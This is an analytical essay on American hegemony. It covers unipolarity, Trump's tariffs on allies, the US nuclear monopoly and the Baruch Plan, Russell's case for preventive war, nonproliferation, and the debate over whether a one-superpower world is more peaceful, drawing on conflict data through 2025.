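Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, ask whether such behavior came from President George W. Bush or from the lack of any rival. Their figures show that acting alone had become cheap. In 2006 the United States accounted for 46% of the world's military spending, but this took only about 4% of its income, compared with an average of nearly 10% between 1950 and 1970. President Clinton had also bombed Serbia in 1999 without the Security Council's approval, though with NATO's. So the lack of a rival probably made such wars more tempting, even if another president might not have chosen to invade Iraq.

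### Tariffs on allies

In 1971 and 2003 American leaders broke particular rules while still claiming to lead a cooperative order. Walt (2026), a scholar of alliances, thinks President Trump's second term is different in kind. *The Predatory Hegemon* describes the United States as a benevolent hegemon toward its close allies during the Cold War, a careless one after it, and a predatory one now. A predatory hegemon tries to gain more than its partner from every deal, and prefers a bad deal that leaves the partner worse off to a good one that benefits the partner more.

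Walt gives many examples. In July 2025 Trump put a 40% tariff on Brazil to make it pardon its former president, Jair Bolsonaro, but Brazil did not. He raised India's rate to 50%. The European Union accepted a one-sided trade deal in July, hoping to keep American support for Ukraine, and Japan and South Korea promised large investments in return for lower tariffs. Trump repeatedly demanded Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a founding member of NATO, and threatened tariffs on European countries that objected. In December Denmark's military intelligence service warned that the United States no longer ruled out using force "even against allies".

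Keohane and Nye explain why the pressure works at first. A country that buys more from its trading partner than it sells can threaten to cut more imports than the partner can in return. The European Union sells the United States about 1.6 times as much as it buys, Japan about 1.8 times and China about 3 times. By this measure China should be the easiest to coerce, but it controls the refining of rare earth metals, which American industry needs, and by early 2026 Trump had suspended the trade war with it. The allies had less to threaten in return, and they relied on the United States for their defense. Decades of strategic restraint had also built trust, which made them easier to exploit.

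The backlash has been cautious so far. According to Walt, Canada aims to double its exports to countries other than the United States within a decade. The European Union has signed trade agreements with Indonesia, Mexico and the South American bloc Mercosur, and Vietnam has expanded its military ties with Russia. These arrangements take years to produce results, so neither the present compliance nor the early resistance shows how the policy will end.

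The administration's defenders also have a case. The White House says the new deals help American farmers and workers. NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise their defense and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035. Walt replies that spending was already rising, largely because Russia had invaded Ukraine. Still, American presidents had complained for decades about the unequal burden that Olson described. The Hoover Institution's *From the Postwar Order to the Trump Doctrine* (2026) adds that interventions abroad and divisions at home had already weakened public confidence in the old approach.

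Scholars disagree about whether the United States could have continued to sustain the postwar order. Kagan (2026), in *America vs. the World*, argues that it remained strong enough to do so and chose not to. Mark Leonard, interviewed for Monocle's *The future of international relations*, calls Trump more a symptom than a cause of disorder. The American share of world output is about a quarter, much as it was in 2006, which supports Kagan. But China's share has roughly tripled since then, so the United States now has a major economic rival.

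Skidelsky (2026), in *What comes after America’s retreat?*, treats the tariffs and the quarrels within NATO as parts of a single retreat from hegemony, but has to ask how the bombing of Iran fits in. Walt's description better fits uses of force such as that bombing and the capture of Venezuela's president in January 2026. The United States gave up much of its restraint but kept using its power. Nye (2025) suggested that we may not know until 2029 whether this will last.

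### Was it the institutions, democracy or the Soviet Union?

Contrary to hegemonic stability theory, the political scientist Dominic Tierney argues in *Why Global Order Needs Disorder* (2021) that a powerful state builds and sustains a liberal order because others contest its position. He argues that a rival gives the state a reason to care whether its allies are rich and loyal, and helps unite its own people. In *Does America Need an Enemy?*, published in The National Interest, he adds that Americans may especially need an opponent because they share political ideals but not a common ancestry. Lascurettes (2021), in *The Life and Times of America's Liberal International Order*, similarly finds that leading states have often designed orders to exclude and weaken their competitors.

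Events between 1944 and 1948 support Tierney more on generosity than on institutions. The Bretton Woods agreement came before the Cold War, and Soviet delegates helped negotiate it. But the United States was the same democracy, with the same institutions, when it lent to Britain on harsh terms in 1946 and when it gave Europe grants two years later. The biggest change in between was in its relations with Moscow. According to the Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics*, even Ikenberry, writing with Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, says that Cold War commitments "served primarily" to keep Soviet power out of the world's richest and most important regions.

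Rivalry also explains much of the difference in how the United States treated West Germany and Guatemala. It needed German industry and German soldiers, so it had to keep Germans reasonably content. It needed only that Guatemala not side with Moscow, and a dictator could ensure that. Fear of the Soviet Union thus made Washington generous in Europe and ruthless in Central America. American democracy cannot explain the difference, because the same voters elected the presidents who carried out both policies. Nor can the existence of institutions, since the charter of the Organization of American States had a stricter rule against intervention than anything in the NATO treaty.

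Democracy did restrain presidents when people were paying attention. Friedman (2024) notes that Truman and Eisenhower knew most citizens disapproved of sending troops to topple foreign governments. This may help explain why covert attempts outnumbered overt ones by more than ten to one, though covert operations were also cheaper. Nedal and Schramm (2025), in *Tip-toeing through the Tulips with Congress*, used speeches in Congress to measure legislators' attention to covert action and found that presidents started fewer operations when Congress talked about them more.

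American covert interventions peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, fell to a low in the mid-to-late 1970s and rose again under President Reagan. The fall began before Congress reformed its oversight between 1973 and 1975, and the later rise came while many of the new rules were still in force. Nedal and Schramm therefore think that politicians' attention mattered more than formal rules. Better relations with Moscow in the 1970s could explain part of the pattern, but Nedal and Schramm argue that the dates do not fit well. If they are right, American democracy gave Guatemalans some protection, but only when American politicians were paying attention.

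The institutional explanation fits the period after 1991 best. If the Soviet threat had been holding the order together, the order should have weakened soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. Instead, governments founded the World Trade Organization in 1995, and NATO admitted three former members of the Soviet alliance in 1999. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, pointed out that many realist scholars had expected the order to weaken. The 2003 invasion of Iraq then showed that the institutions could outlive the threat without doing much to restrain the United States.

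None of the three explanations easily accounts for the events of 2025 and 2026. The United States still held elections, NATO and the World Trade Organization still existed, and China was a stronger economic rival than the Soviet Union had ever been. Tierney could reply that Americans do not fear China as they feared the Soviet Union, but then we would need to measure that fear before seeing how the government behaves. Kupchan and Trubowitz (2007) give a more promising explanation in *Dead Center*. They argue that American partnership abroad depended on foreign threats and on agreement between the parties at home, and little of that agreement was left by 2025.

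American law also made it easy for one president to change course. Since 1934, Congress had been giving presidents some of its power over tariffs, because presidents were then more likely to lower them. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026), a defense of the old system in Foreign Affairs, argues that the system succeeded in large part because every president before Trump believed in it and had enough public support to defend it. If so, the allies had been relying on the convictions of presidents they could not elect or remove.

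## What did the United States do with its nuclear monopoly?

The United States destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with atomic bombs in August 1945, killing between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the usual estimates. It remained the only country with such bombs until the Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949. Until then, no treaty or rival arsenal limited what an American president could do with nuclear weapons. There is no closer historical precedent for one state alone possessing a decisive technology.

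### A small arsenal

The United States had far fewer bombs than most people believed. Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, counts 6 for 1945, 11 for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Other series are lower, at about 2, 9, 13, 50 and 170 for the same years. What should count as a bomb is unclear, because the military stored the weapons in pieces. In April 1947 it probably had the parts for seven. President Truman was visibly shocked that year to learn how few there were, according to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

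Secrecy kept even the military from knowing how few bombs the country had. About a month after Hiroshima, when the United States had material for one or two bombs, the Army Air Forces asked for at least 123 and ideally 466, according to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog. A war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about 7.

The bombs were also hard to deliver. Each weighed over five tons, and trained technicians needed almost a day to assemble one, according to Weapons and Warfare. As late as 1948, only about 30 B-29 bombers could carry them. All were based in New Mexico and needed foreign airfields to reach most Soviet cities. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that summer, the United States sent 60 B-29s to Britain as a warning, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb.

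The Soviet Union was much stronger on land. Western intelligence estimated that it had 175 divisions and about 4 million men. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev later put the number of men at 2.9 million for 1948, and many of the divisions were well below full strength. But the United States had cut its own forces from 12 million to about 1.5 million in two years, and few of those were in Europe. In a letter, *BR to Walter W. Marseille, 5 May 1948*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell reported that the professional strategists he had asked thought neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviet army from reaching the English Channel.

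In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. The committee expected the attack to kill about 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industry by 30 to 40%, but not to force a surrender. It thought Soviet armies could still advance into Western Europe. The Soviet Union had lost about ten times as many people in the war against Germany without surrendering.

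The monopoly never gave the United States a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense of a lead large enough for world domination. The United States could have killed millions of people and would probably have won a long war, but it could not have disarmed the Soviet Union quickly or occupied it. It came closer to a decisive advantage in the early 1950s, after the monopoly had ended, when it had more than a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union had perhaps a hundred.

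The bomb was not much use in diplomacy either. Secretary of State James Byrnes expected it to give him leverage in his meetings with Soviet leaders, but by late 1945 he had concluded that it was not helping. The monopoly did not prevent the Communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the Berlin blockade, which began four months later. It may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe, though historians have found little evidence that Stalin was planning one.

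### The Baruch Plan

The American government seriously considered giving up the bomb. In March 1946 a group of experts that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer finished the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a plan for the State Department. They assumed that inspectors alone could not catch every cheater, so they proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every activity that could lead to a weapon. Countries could still operate power reactors under license.

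The Authority would spread its plants across several countries. If the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory, no country would have all of them. The experts also hoped to "denature" reactor fuel so that nobody could easily make bombs from it, but this did not work.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of Moscow, according to OSTI's *International control*. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the plan at the United Nations, added them. Under the Baruch Plan of June 1946, violators would face swift and certain punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to prevent it. Private companies would keep much of the mining. The United States would eliminate its stockpile only once the plan's international authority could ensure that no other state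 could build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban atomic weapons at once and destroy them within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

Neither side could safely take the first step the other proposed. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources. The Americans would then know what the Soviet Union had and where, while still holding all the bombs, and could abandon the process with little to lose. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, said that the Soviets had only two cards, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. Under Gromyko's sequence, by contrast, the Americans would have had no bombs within three months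 and no reliable way to tell whether the Soviet Union was building any.

Inspection made this commitment problem worse, because inspectors with enough access to reassure Washington would also have learned which places to bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any scheme that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to Moscow like an existential threat.

Both governments were also unsure whether they wanted an agreement. Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection, according to documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, but according to the collection's commentary, this does not mean he thought a deal possible or desirable. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Baruch believed the United States could get what it wanted by insisting,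 because it alone had the bomb.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the veto, which mattered little for enforcing the treaty. Time's *Atomic Age* pointed out that a state determined enough to break the treaty would probably also refuse to accept punishment, and the other members could then go to war whatever the Security Council decided. On December 30, 1946, the UN's atomic commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further.

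Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that better diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. In 1944, the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the project before there was a bomb to bargain over. Roosevelt came away from their meeting wondering whether Bohr was a security risk. An offer in 1944 would have been easier to believe, but Stalin's spies were already reporting on the project, and he might well have kept building anyway.

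### Threatening war to get a world government

If the Soviet Union would not accept international control, the United States could try to impose it. The best-known person to propose this was Russell, who had gone to prison for his pacifist writing during the First World War. He thought only a world government with a monopoly on major weapons could prevent a nuclear war.

Russell's position changed several times. In a private letter of September 1, 1945, he wrote that only an American war on Russia to establish a world empire could save the world, but that he "should not dream of advocating" it. By October he was proposing in print that an American-led confederation invite the Soviet Union to join, give it time to consider, and go to war if it still refused. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 when Russell wanted to pressure Moscow into accepting international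 control.

Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes calling for immediate war from threatening war unless the Soviets agreed. From 1945 to 1947, Russell publicly supported the threat and usually said that Moscow would probably give in. He became more pessimistic after the communist takeover in Czechoslovakia, and in a letter in May 1948 he wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war." He expected such a war to ruin Western Europe, perhaps for centuries, and still thought it "worth while". That November, he told an audience at Westminster School in London that if Soviet aggression continued, a war before Russia had the bomb would be better than submission or a later war.

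In 1953 Russell called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959 he told the BBC that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent. Perkins thinks the earlier denials were accurate, because Russell had only ever supported a conditional threat. The philosopher David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues similarly that Russell made the threat to prevent war. The distinction is fair for 1946, but it does not excuse his 1948 letter, in which he recommended a threat he expected to fail.

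Russell's argument was stronger than it now sounds. Suppose a war in 1948 would have killed 10 million people and a nuclear war in the 1960s would have killed 200 million. A threat with a 30% chance of starting the earlier war would lead to 3 million deaths on average. Even a 2% chance of the later war would lead to 4 million, so the threat would be worth making if it reliably prevented that war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, many people would have put the chance of nuclear war far above 2%.

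The weak point in the argument is the word "reliably". The Harmon committee estimated that an atomic attack would not have made the Soviet Union surrender. Even if the United States had won, it would have had to govern or police the whole Soviet Union, and every other country with uranium and physicists, for as long as it wanted to stop anyone else from building a bomb. Einstein also wanted a world government, but he preferred to invite the Soviet Union and, if it refused, to go ahead without it and let it join later.

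In 1950 Russell forecast that by the end of the century, barring something unforeseeable, humanity would be extinct, it would have fallen back into barbarism after a catastrophe, or a single government would hold a monopoly on the major weapons. UnHerd (2021) notes that none of these happened. Russell had overlooked the possibility that two hostile nuclear powers could coexist for decades. The world may also have been lucky, so his failed forecast does not show that the danger was small.

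### Why the United States did not attack

The shortage of bombs is the simplest explanation for American restraint, but the restraint continued after the shortage ended. In September 1953 President Eisenhower asked his secretary of state in a memorandum whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the most favorable moment. His government ruled out preventive war the following year. He asked his officers what they would do with a victory that left the land from the Elbe to Vladivostok ruined, starving and without a government. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own bombs, at least against Europe, so fear of retaliation may also explain part of the restraint.

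Some of the restraint was moral. The day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody drop another atomic bomb without his approval, and told his cabinet he could not bear to kill another 100,000 people. The Spectator (1947) argued that a peaceful country would have scruples about preventive war, and that the bomb would frighten others only if they believed the country would use it. On this view, Truman's conscience made a threat like Russell's less credible. But moral feeling had limits, since Truman had approved the first two attacks and his military planned to bomb Soviet cities if war came. Perkins describes some of these plans as surprise attacks, though they generally assumed that the Soviet Union had started the war.

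Public opinion also counted against an attack. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers in Manila and elsewhere demonstrated because the army was not sending them home fast enough. A president who wanted to invade and occupy the Soviet Union would have had to call many of them up again.

Most officials expected the monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, expected a Soviet bomb in one or two decades. He believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore and precision industry, and likened it to an oxcart and the United States to an automobile. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most probable date.

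The science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had made a better forecast in 1944, warning that other countries could catch up within four years. Russell (1961), in *Has man a future?*, quotes scientists who in 1945 expected the monopoly to last three or four years. Groves himself helped shorten the monopoly by publishing an official account of how his project had worked, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in translation. False confidence made an attack seem less urgent and a compromise with Moscow seem unnecessary.

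The United States does fairly well on the test of peace, since it did not use its nuclear monopoly to start a war. But it still harmed some weak people. In 1946 the navy moved the 167 inhabitants of Bikini, a Pacific atoll, so that it could test bombs there, and radiation has prevented their community from permanently returning.

### Did American power stop the spread of the bomb?

The United States responded to losing its monopoly by building the much more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union followed. By 1959 the two countries together had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons. Even during the monopoly, American allies wanted their own bombs. In 1946 Congress barred the government from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain, which had helped build the first bomb and had a secret wartime promise of cooperation from Roosevelt. Britain began its own weapons program a few months later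 and tested a bomb in 1952. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964.

President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. Aschenbrenner credits American leadership for this, and in Situational Awareness he models his proposed deal with China on the nuclear bargain.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the five countries that had already tested nuclear bombs could keep them but promised to negotiate toward disarmament. The other members promised never to build any and to accept inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Nonproliferation is largely a public good, because every country gains when fewer states have nuclear weapons. The five gained most because they also kept their own weapons, and they have not disarmed.

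The United States did much of the work of limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. It ran the first inspections itself, through agreements with individual countries, before handing them to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It still provides about a quarter of the agency's regular budget. Its largest contribution has been its promise to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan, which gave them less reason to build their own bombs. Each new nuclear state would have limited what the United States could do, so the country had a large stake of its own, which fits Olson's argument.

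American pressure worked best on countries that relied on American protection. The United States stopped weapons programs in South Korea and Taiwan in the 1970s. It had less success with France. *Explaining the non-proliferation regime* (Smith, 1987) reports that American objections in 1956 and 1965 kept France from buying Canadian uranium without restrictions on its use, but France had its own uranium and built an arsenal anyway. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three have nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

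The timing also counts against Aschenbrenner's explanation. If the treaty had depended on an American lead, its best chance would have been in 1946, but Stalin refused the American offer. By 1968 the Soviet Union had around 9,000 warheads, and it co-wrote the treaty. Moscow especially wanted to keep the bomb out of West German hands, and Washington gave up a plan for a shared NATO nuclear fleet partly to get Soviet agreement.

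The United States and the Soviet Union kept cooperating against the spread of nuclear weapons even when relations were poor. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Moscow told Washington, and pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon the test. South Africa later built six bombs in secret, but dismantled them around 1990 and then joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe the nonproliferation system as collusion between the superpowers, each of which restrained its own allies and clients.

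Smith found that hegemonic stability theory could not adequately explain the system, and nor could Keohane's argument that selfish states create institutions to make agreements easier. Smith thought that both neglected what governments had learned about nuclear weapons. Such learning would help explain why Sweden, which was rich, neutral and technically able to build a bomb, gave up its program in the 1960s after a long public debate. But learning is difficult to measure, and India, Pakistan and North Korea drew the opposite lesson.

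Nonproliferation therefore looks more like the work of a small group than of a hegemon, though American protection of its allies was probably essential. The nuclear monopoly is also only one case, and a lead in AI might last longer or grow larger. Still, it gives little support to the idea that a country should first win and then dictate the rules. The United States could not use its monopoly to control the Soviet Union, and Stalin would not stake his security on an American promise to give up the bomb later. The United States got lasting limits on the spread of nuclear weapons only with the help of the Soviet Union, which it had failed to stop from building its own.

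## Is a world with one great power more peaceful?

For at least two decades after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, only the United States could send large forces across oceans and keep them there. These years are the best evidence on whether independent states fight less when one of them is far stronger than the rest, because Rome was an empire and Victorian Britain had equals on land.

### No contest for first place

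Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that the American lead would be both lasting and peaceful, though many scholars in the 1990s expected it to be brief. Great powers had often fought over which of them would lead, but Wohlforth thought nobody would start such a war because the United States was too far ahead for anyone to hope to win.

He also expected less rivalry among the countries just below the top. Where several powers are roughly equal, each has to watch whom the others arm against and ally with. The United States had the means to calm these fears and its own reasons for doing so. Japan, for example, can keep fairly small armed forces because American troops help protect it, so its neighbors have less to fear from it. If a quarrel broke out and Washington took a side, everyone would know who would win. Balancing against the United States, by arming or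 forming alliances to check it, would be too great a burden for most governments.

Wohlforth did not predict the end of war. He thought the argument applied less well to quarrels between regional powers, or between a regional power and a weak country without close American ties. The argument also depended on the United States staying involved abroad, and he considered American withdrawal the main threat to the arrangement.

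A decade later Wohlforth, in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War*, added an argument from psychology. People want high rank for its own sake, as well as for the safety and wealth it may bring, and they want it for their countries too. A country's rank depends partly on its strength. When several countries are about equally strong, each can claim to deserve a higher rank than the others grant it, and they may fight over things of little practical value. When one country is far ahead, its rank is not in doubt. Wohlforth concluded that a return to two or more great powers would make war more likely, even between countries with little material reason to fight.

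The Crimean War fits this idea well, since it grew out of a dispute between France and Russia over the rights of Catholic and Orthodox Christians at shrines in Palestine. But the idea is hard to test because, as Wohlforth acknowledged, governments rarely pursue status separately from their other aims. A clear ranking can also cause resentment. Russian leaders have complained since the 1990s about their country's lost standing, even though they knew the United States was stronger.

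### Weak states without a protector

In *Unrest Assured* (winter 2011), Monteiro agreed with Wohlforth that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one, but thought Wohlforth had overlooked the wars that the one great power would fight against weak states.

Monteiro divides the other states by whether they could deter the strongest one. He calls a state a "major power" if it has a reasonable chance of avoiding defeat when the strongest state attacks it, which he takes to include every country with nuclear weapons, and a "minor power" if it does not. During the Cold War, a minor power threatened by Washington could turn to Moscow, and one threatened by Moscow could turn to Washington. Under unipolarity, a minor power has nobody to turn to, because the major powers can defend themselves but usually cannot or will not defend anyone else.

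Most minor powers go along with the strongest state. Some resist, especially those with a grievance against one of its regional allies, because they have less to lose. They cannot be sure what the strongest state intends, and their best protection would be nuclear weapons.

Suppose a government sees a 40% chance that the United States will overthrow it within ten years if it remains weak, and a 30% chance that the United States will attack before it can finish a bomb. If a finished bomb would make it safe, building one is less risky than staying weak. Washington could promise to leave a disarmed government alone, but this is another commitment problem, because Washington could later break its promise and no rival could punish it. Libya gave up its nuclear program in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi.

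The United States also has reasons to act before a hostile government gets a nuclear bomb. The bomb would protect that government from American pressure almost permanently, and might lead its neighbors to build bombs too. Each side therefore has a motive to fight or resist now rather than accept a worse position later.

How often this happens depends on which of three strategies the great power follows. Under "defensive dominance" it tries to preserve existing borders, alliances and the balance of military strength. War can still result, because weak states do not know how much change the great power will tolerate. Saddam Hussein thought the United States would accept his seizure of Kuwait in 1990. After Iraq's defeat, Iraqi foreign minister Tariq Aziz complained, "We don't have a patron anymore". In 1999 Serbia counted on Russian help against NATO's bombing over Kosovo, but within two months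 Russia was pressing Serbia to settle.

In "offensive dominance," the great power tries to change borders, alliances or the balance of strength in its favor, as the United States did in the Middle East after the September 11 attacks. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. Two weeks after Baghdad fell, North Korean officials told the Americans that their country already had some. The invasion had given North Korea, also a weak state, a reason to arm faster.

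"Disengagement" means leaving other regions alone. The great power then avoids most wars itself, but regional powers may fight each other. Monteiro concedes that the United States has not tried this worldwide, but he thinks it largely disengaged from Africa after leaving Somalia in 1994. That year the Rwandan genocide killed at least half a million people, and from 1998 several African states fought a war in Congo. These conflicts fit his prediction, though they had local causes that American troops might not have removed.

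In *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 3* (Wohlforth, Beckley and colleagues, 2015), a discussion of Monteiro's later book, the political scientist Michael Beckley doubts that unipolarity is to blame. Great powers often attacked weak states during the Cold War, when a small country's choice of side seemed to matter everywhere. Without a rival, the United States can attack a weak state more easily but has less reason to care what that state does. He adds that no country had started a nuclear weapons program since 1991, and that Iran, Iraq and North Korea had all started theirs earlier. Syria is probably an exception, since it was building a reactor with North Korean help when Israel bombed the site in 2007.

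Beckley's examples show that weak states want nuclear weapons under any distribution of power, but they count less against Monteiro's claim about what happens when nobody protects such a state. In 2011 Monteiro expected Iran to continue its nuclear program and the United States to oppose it, by force if necessary. The United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Russia and China protested but did not defend them. *Conflict Trends* (Rustad 2026) describes a war between the United States and Iran in 2026.

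Monteiro limits his theory to states that remain largely free to act. If one state could control the foreign policy of all the others, he writes, the system would become a hierarchy and the theory would no longer apply. He calls a state with that much control a hegemon, a stronger meaning of the word than usual. The theory might also no longer apply if one state could destroy every other state's nuclear forces in a first strike. His prediction of recurring wars therefore covers a large lead in power but not a decisive strategic advantage.

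### How the measure decides the result

Monteiro compared the three kinds of system using the Correlates of War data, a standard list of wars between states that killed at least 1,000 people in battle. He counted in great-power years, so a calendar year with six great powers counts as six. The last row of the table divides his number of wars by calendar years instead.

| | Multipolarity, 1816–1945 | Bipolarity, 1946–1989 | Unipolarity, 1990–2011 |
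|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 130 | 44 | 22 |
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Great-power years at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |
| Wars per great-power year | 4.2% | 3.4% | 18.2% |
| Wars per calendar year | 25% | 7% | 18% |

By Monteiro's measures, unipolarity looks by far the most warlike system. He describes the 4.2%, 3.4% and 18.2% as the chance that a war involving a great power would break out in any given year, but they are rates per great-power year. Between 1816 and 1945 there were about six great powers at a time, so the rate per great-power year is about six times lower than the rate per calendar year. If one of six great powers fought constantly and the other five never did, only 17% of great-power years would be spent at war, though every calendar year would have a great-power war. Under unipolarity the two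 rates are the same because there is only one great power.

His count of 33 appears to include each war only once, however many great powers joined it. This lowers the multipolar rate further, because the First World War adds one war to the numerator while all eight great powers add years to the denominator. Eight great powers on his list fought in the First World War and seven in the Second, so counting each power's entry separately would raise the total from 33 to 46 and the rate from 4.2% to 5.8%, before applying the same correction to smaller wars.

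Per calendar year, a war involving a great power began about once every four years under multipolarity, once every fifteen under bipolarity and once every five or six under unipolarity. By this measure, unipolarity falls between the other two. The difference between unipolarity and bipolarity could be chance, since the two periods together had only seven such wars, four of them in the 22 years of unipolarity. If these wars had been equally likely throughout the 66 years, there would still have been about a 17% chance of four or more beginning in those 22 years.

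The figure of 59% also depends on counting the American war in Afghanistan. The 13 American years at war are 1991, 1999 and every year from 2001 to 2011, when American troops were in Afghanistan. For most of that time they were helping the Afghan government fight rebels. Soviet troops did much the same there from December 1979 to February 1989, but the 14 years at war that Monteiro counts for the Cold War cannot include that war, because the wars in Korea and Vietnam account for 13 of them.

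The gap narrows if we count the Soviet war in Afghanistan as well as the American one, which raises the bipolar figure from 16% to 28%. If we instead count only the years in which the United States fought another government's forces (1991, 1999, 2001 and 2003), the unipolar figure falls to 18%, the same as under multipolarity.

Monteiro's measure is still reasonable for the narrower question of how often the United States would be at war as the only great power, which matters to an American deciding whether the country should try to remain one. From 1990 to 2011, it was at war more than half the time. By Monteiro's reckoning, those years made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's years at war. His figures are much less informative about how dangerous the world was for everyone else.

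### Counting the dead instead

Wohlforth made a similar complaint in his reply, calling Monteiro's measures "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, preferred to look at the number of wars, the number of deaths they caused and, perhaps best of all, a person's chance of dying in organized violence. He wrote that the world was, by all of these measures, living through its most peaceful period since the modern system of states began in the seventeenth century.

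The comparison with the Cold War supports him on deaths. The wars in Korea and Vietnam killed several million people, while the four American wars on Monteiro's list killed hundreds of thousands. Monteiro's count also leaves out the covert American interventions of the Cold War. Monteiro accepts that wars after 1990 may have been less deadly, but he doubts that unipolarity was the reason. He suggests that any decline came partly from the American military's use of expensive technology to keep casualties down.

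Wohlforth also conceded that American strength could not by itself explain peace among the major powers, which depended on Washington's choice to protect Europe and East Asia, and that his earlier work had little to say about weak states. But he pointed out that well over 90% of the casualties and costs of American wars since 1990 came from fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan, and a theory about relations between governments does not readily explain such fighting. He had thought that unipolarity permitted these interventions but did not require them, so the United States might learn to avoid them, as it had largely stopped sending its own armies into such wars after Vietnam.

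### The record to 2025

Wohlforth wrote just before the conflict figures got worse. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) finds that every year since 2013 has been more violent than nearly every earlier year since the Cold War. Rustad, who led the work, reports more battle deaths in the five years to 2025 than in the previous twenty.

According to *UCDP* (2026), Uppsala University's summary of its conflict data, 65 armed conflicts in 2025 involved at least one government, the most since records began in 1946. Thirteen of them each killed at least 1,000 people in battle, the most since 1992. About 244,600 people died in organized violence of all kinds, including massacres of civilians. DW reports that only 1994 and 2021 have been deadlier since the Cold War. The war between Russia and Ukraine caused 62% of the battle deaths.

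Wars between states had been rare for decades, but conflicts between states rose from two in 2023 to eight in 2025. NPR's *Conflicts on rise globally, highest level since WWII, data shows* lists the fighting in Ukraine and conflicts between Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Thailand and Cambodia, and Afghanistan and Pakistan. It also lists Israel's fighting in Syria and Yemen, and American and British fighting against Yemen's Houthis. SIPRI (2026), the yearbook of a Stockholm research institute, counts only six conflicts, but both counts doubled in a year. The yearbook includes a conflict between Congo and Rwanda but leaves out several of those in the Middle East.

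Most of the eight were small. Uppsala includes a conflict once it kills 25 people in battle in a year, so a border clash can count the same as the war in Ukraine. Business Standard's *2025 saw most state-based conflicts since World War II* (2026) notes that the 1950s had the fewest conflicts of any decade since the Second World War. Yet the Korean War alone killed more than two million people in that decade. There were also fewer than half as many independent states then, so there were fewer that could have conflicts.

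In a world of about 8.2 billion people, the deaths in 2025 come to about 3 per 100,000. The Second World War killed more than 400 per 100,000 a year. By Wohlforth's preferred measure, the present is still far safer than the first half of the twentieth century, but his claim that it is the safest period ever has become harder to defend.

Whether these figures count against him depends on whether the world is still unipolar. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth have argued that it is, with the United States above China and far above everyone else. A Cato Institute article replies that unipolarity is "an artifact of the past". If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, violence has increased greatly under unipolarity; otherwise, the increase may be what Wohlforth predicted would follow the loss of a single leader. The theory is hard to test unless its supporters say in advance what would show that unipolarity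 had ended.

The Uppsala researchers wrote in their study that the record number of interstate conflicts supports those who see "the end of Pax Americana". But co-author Therése Pettersson told NPR that the data cannot show that American policy caused the rise, which began before the present administration took office.

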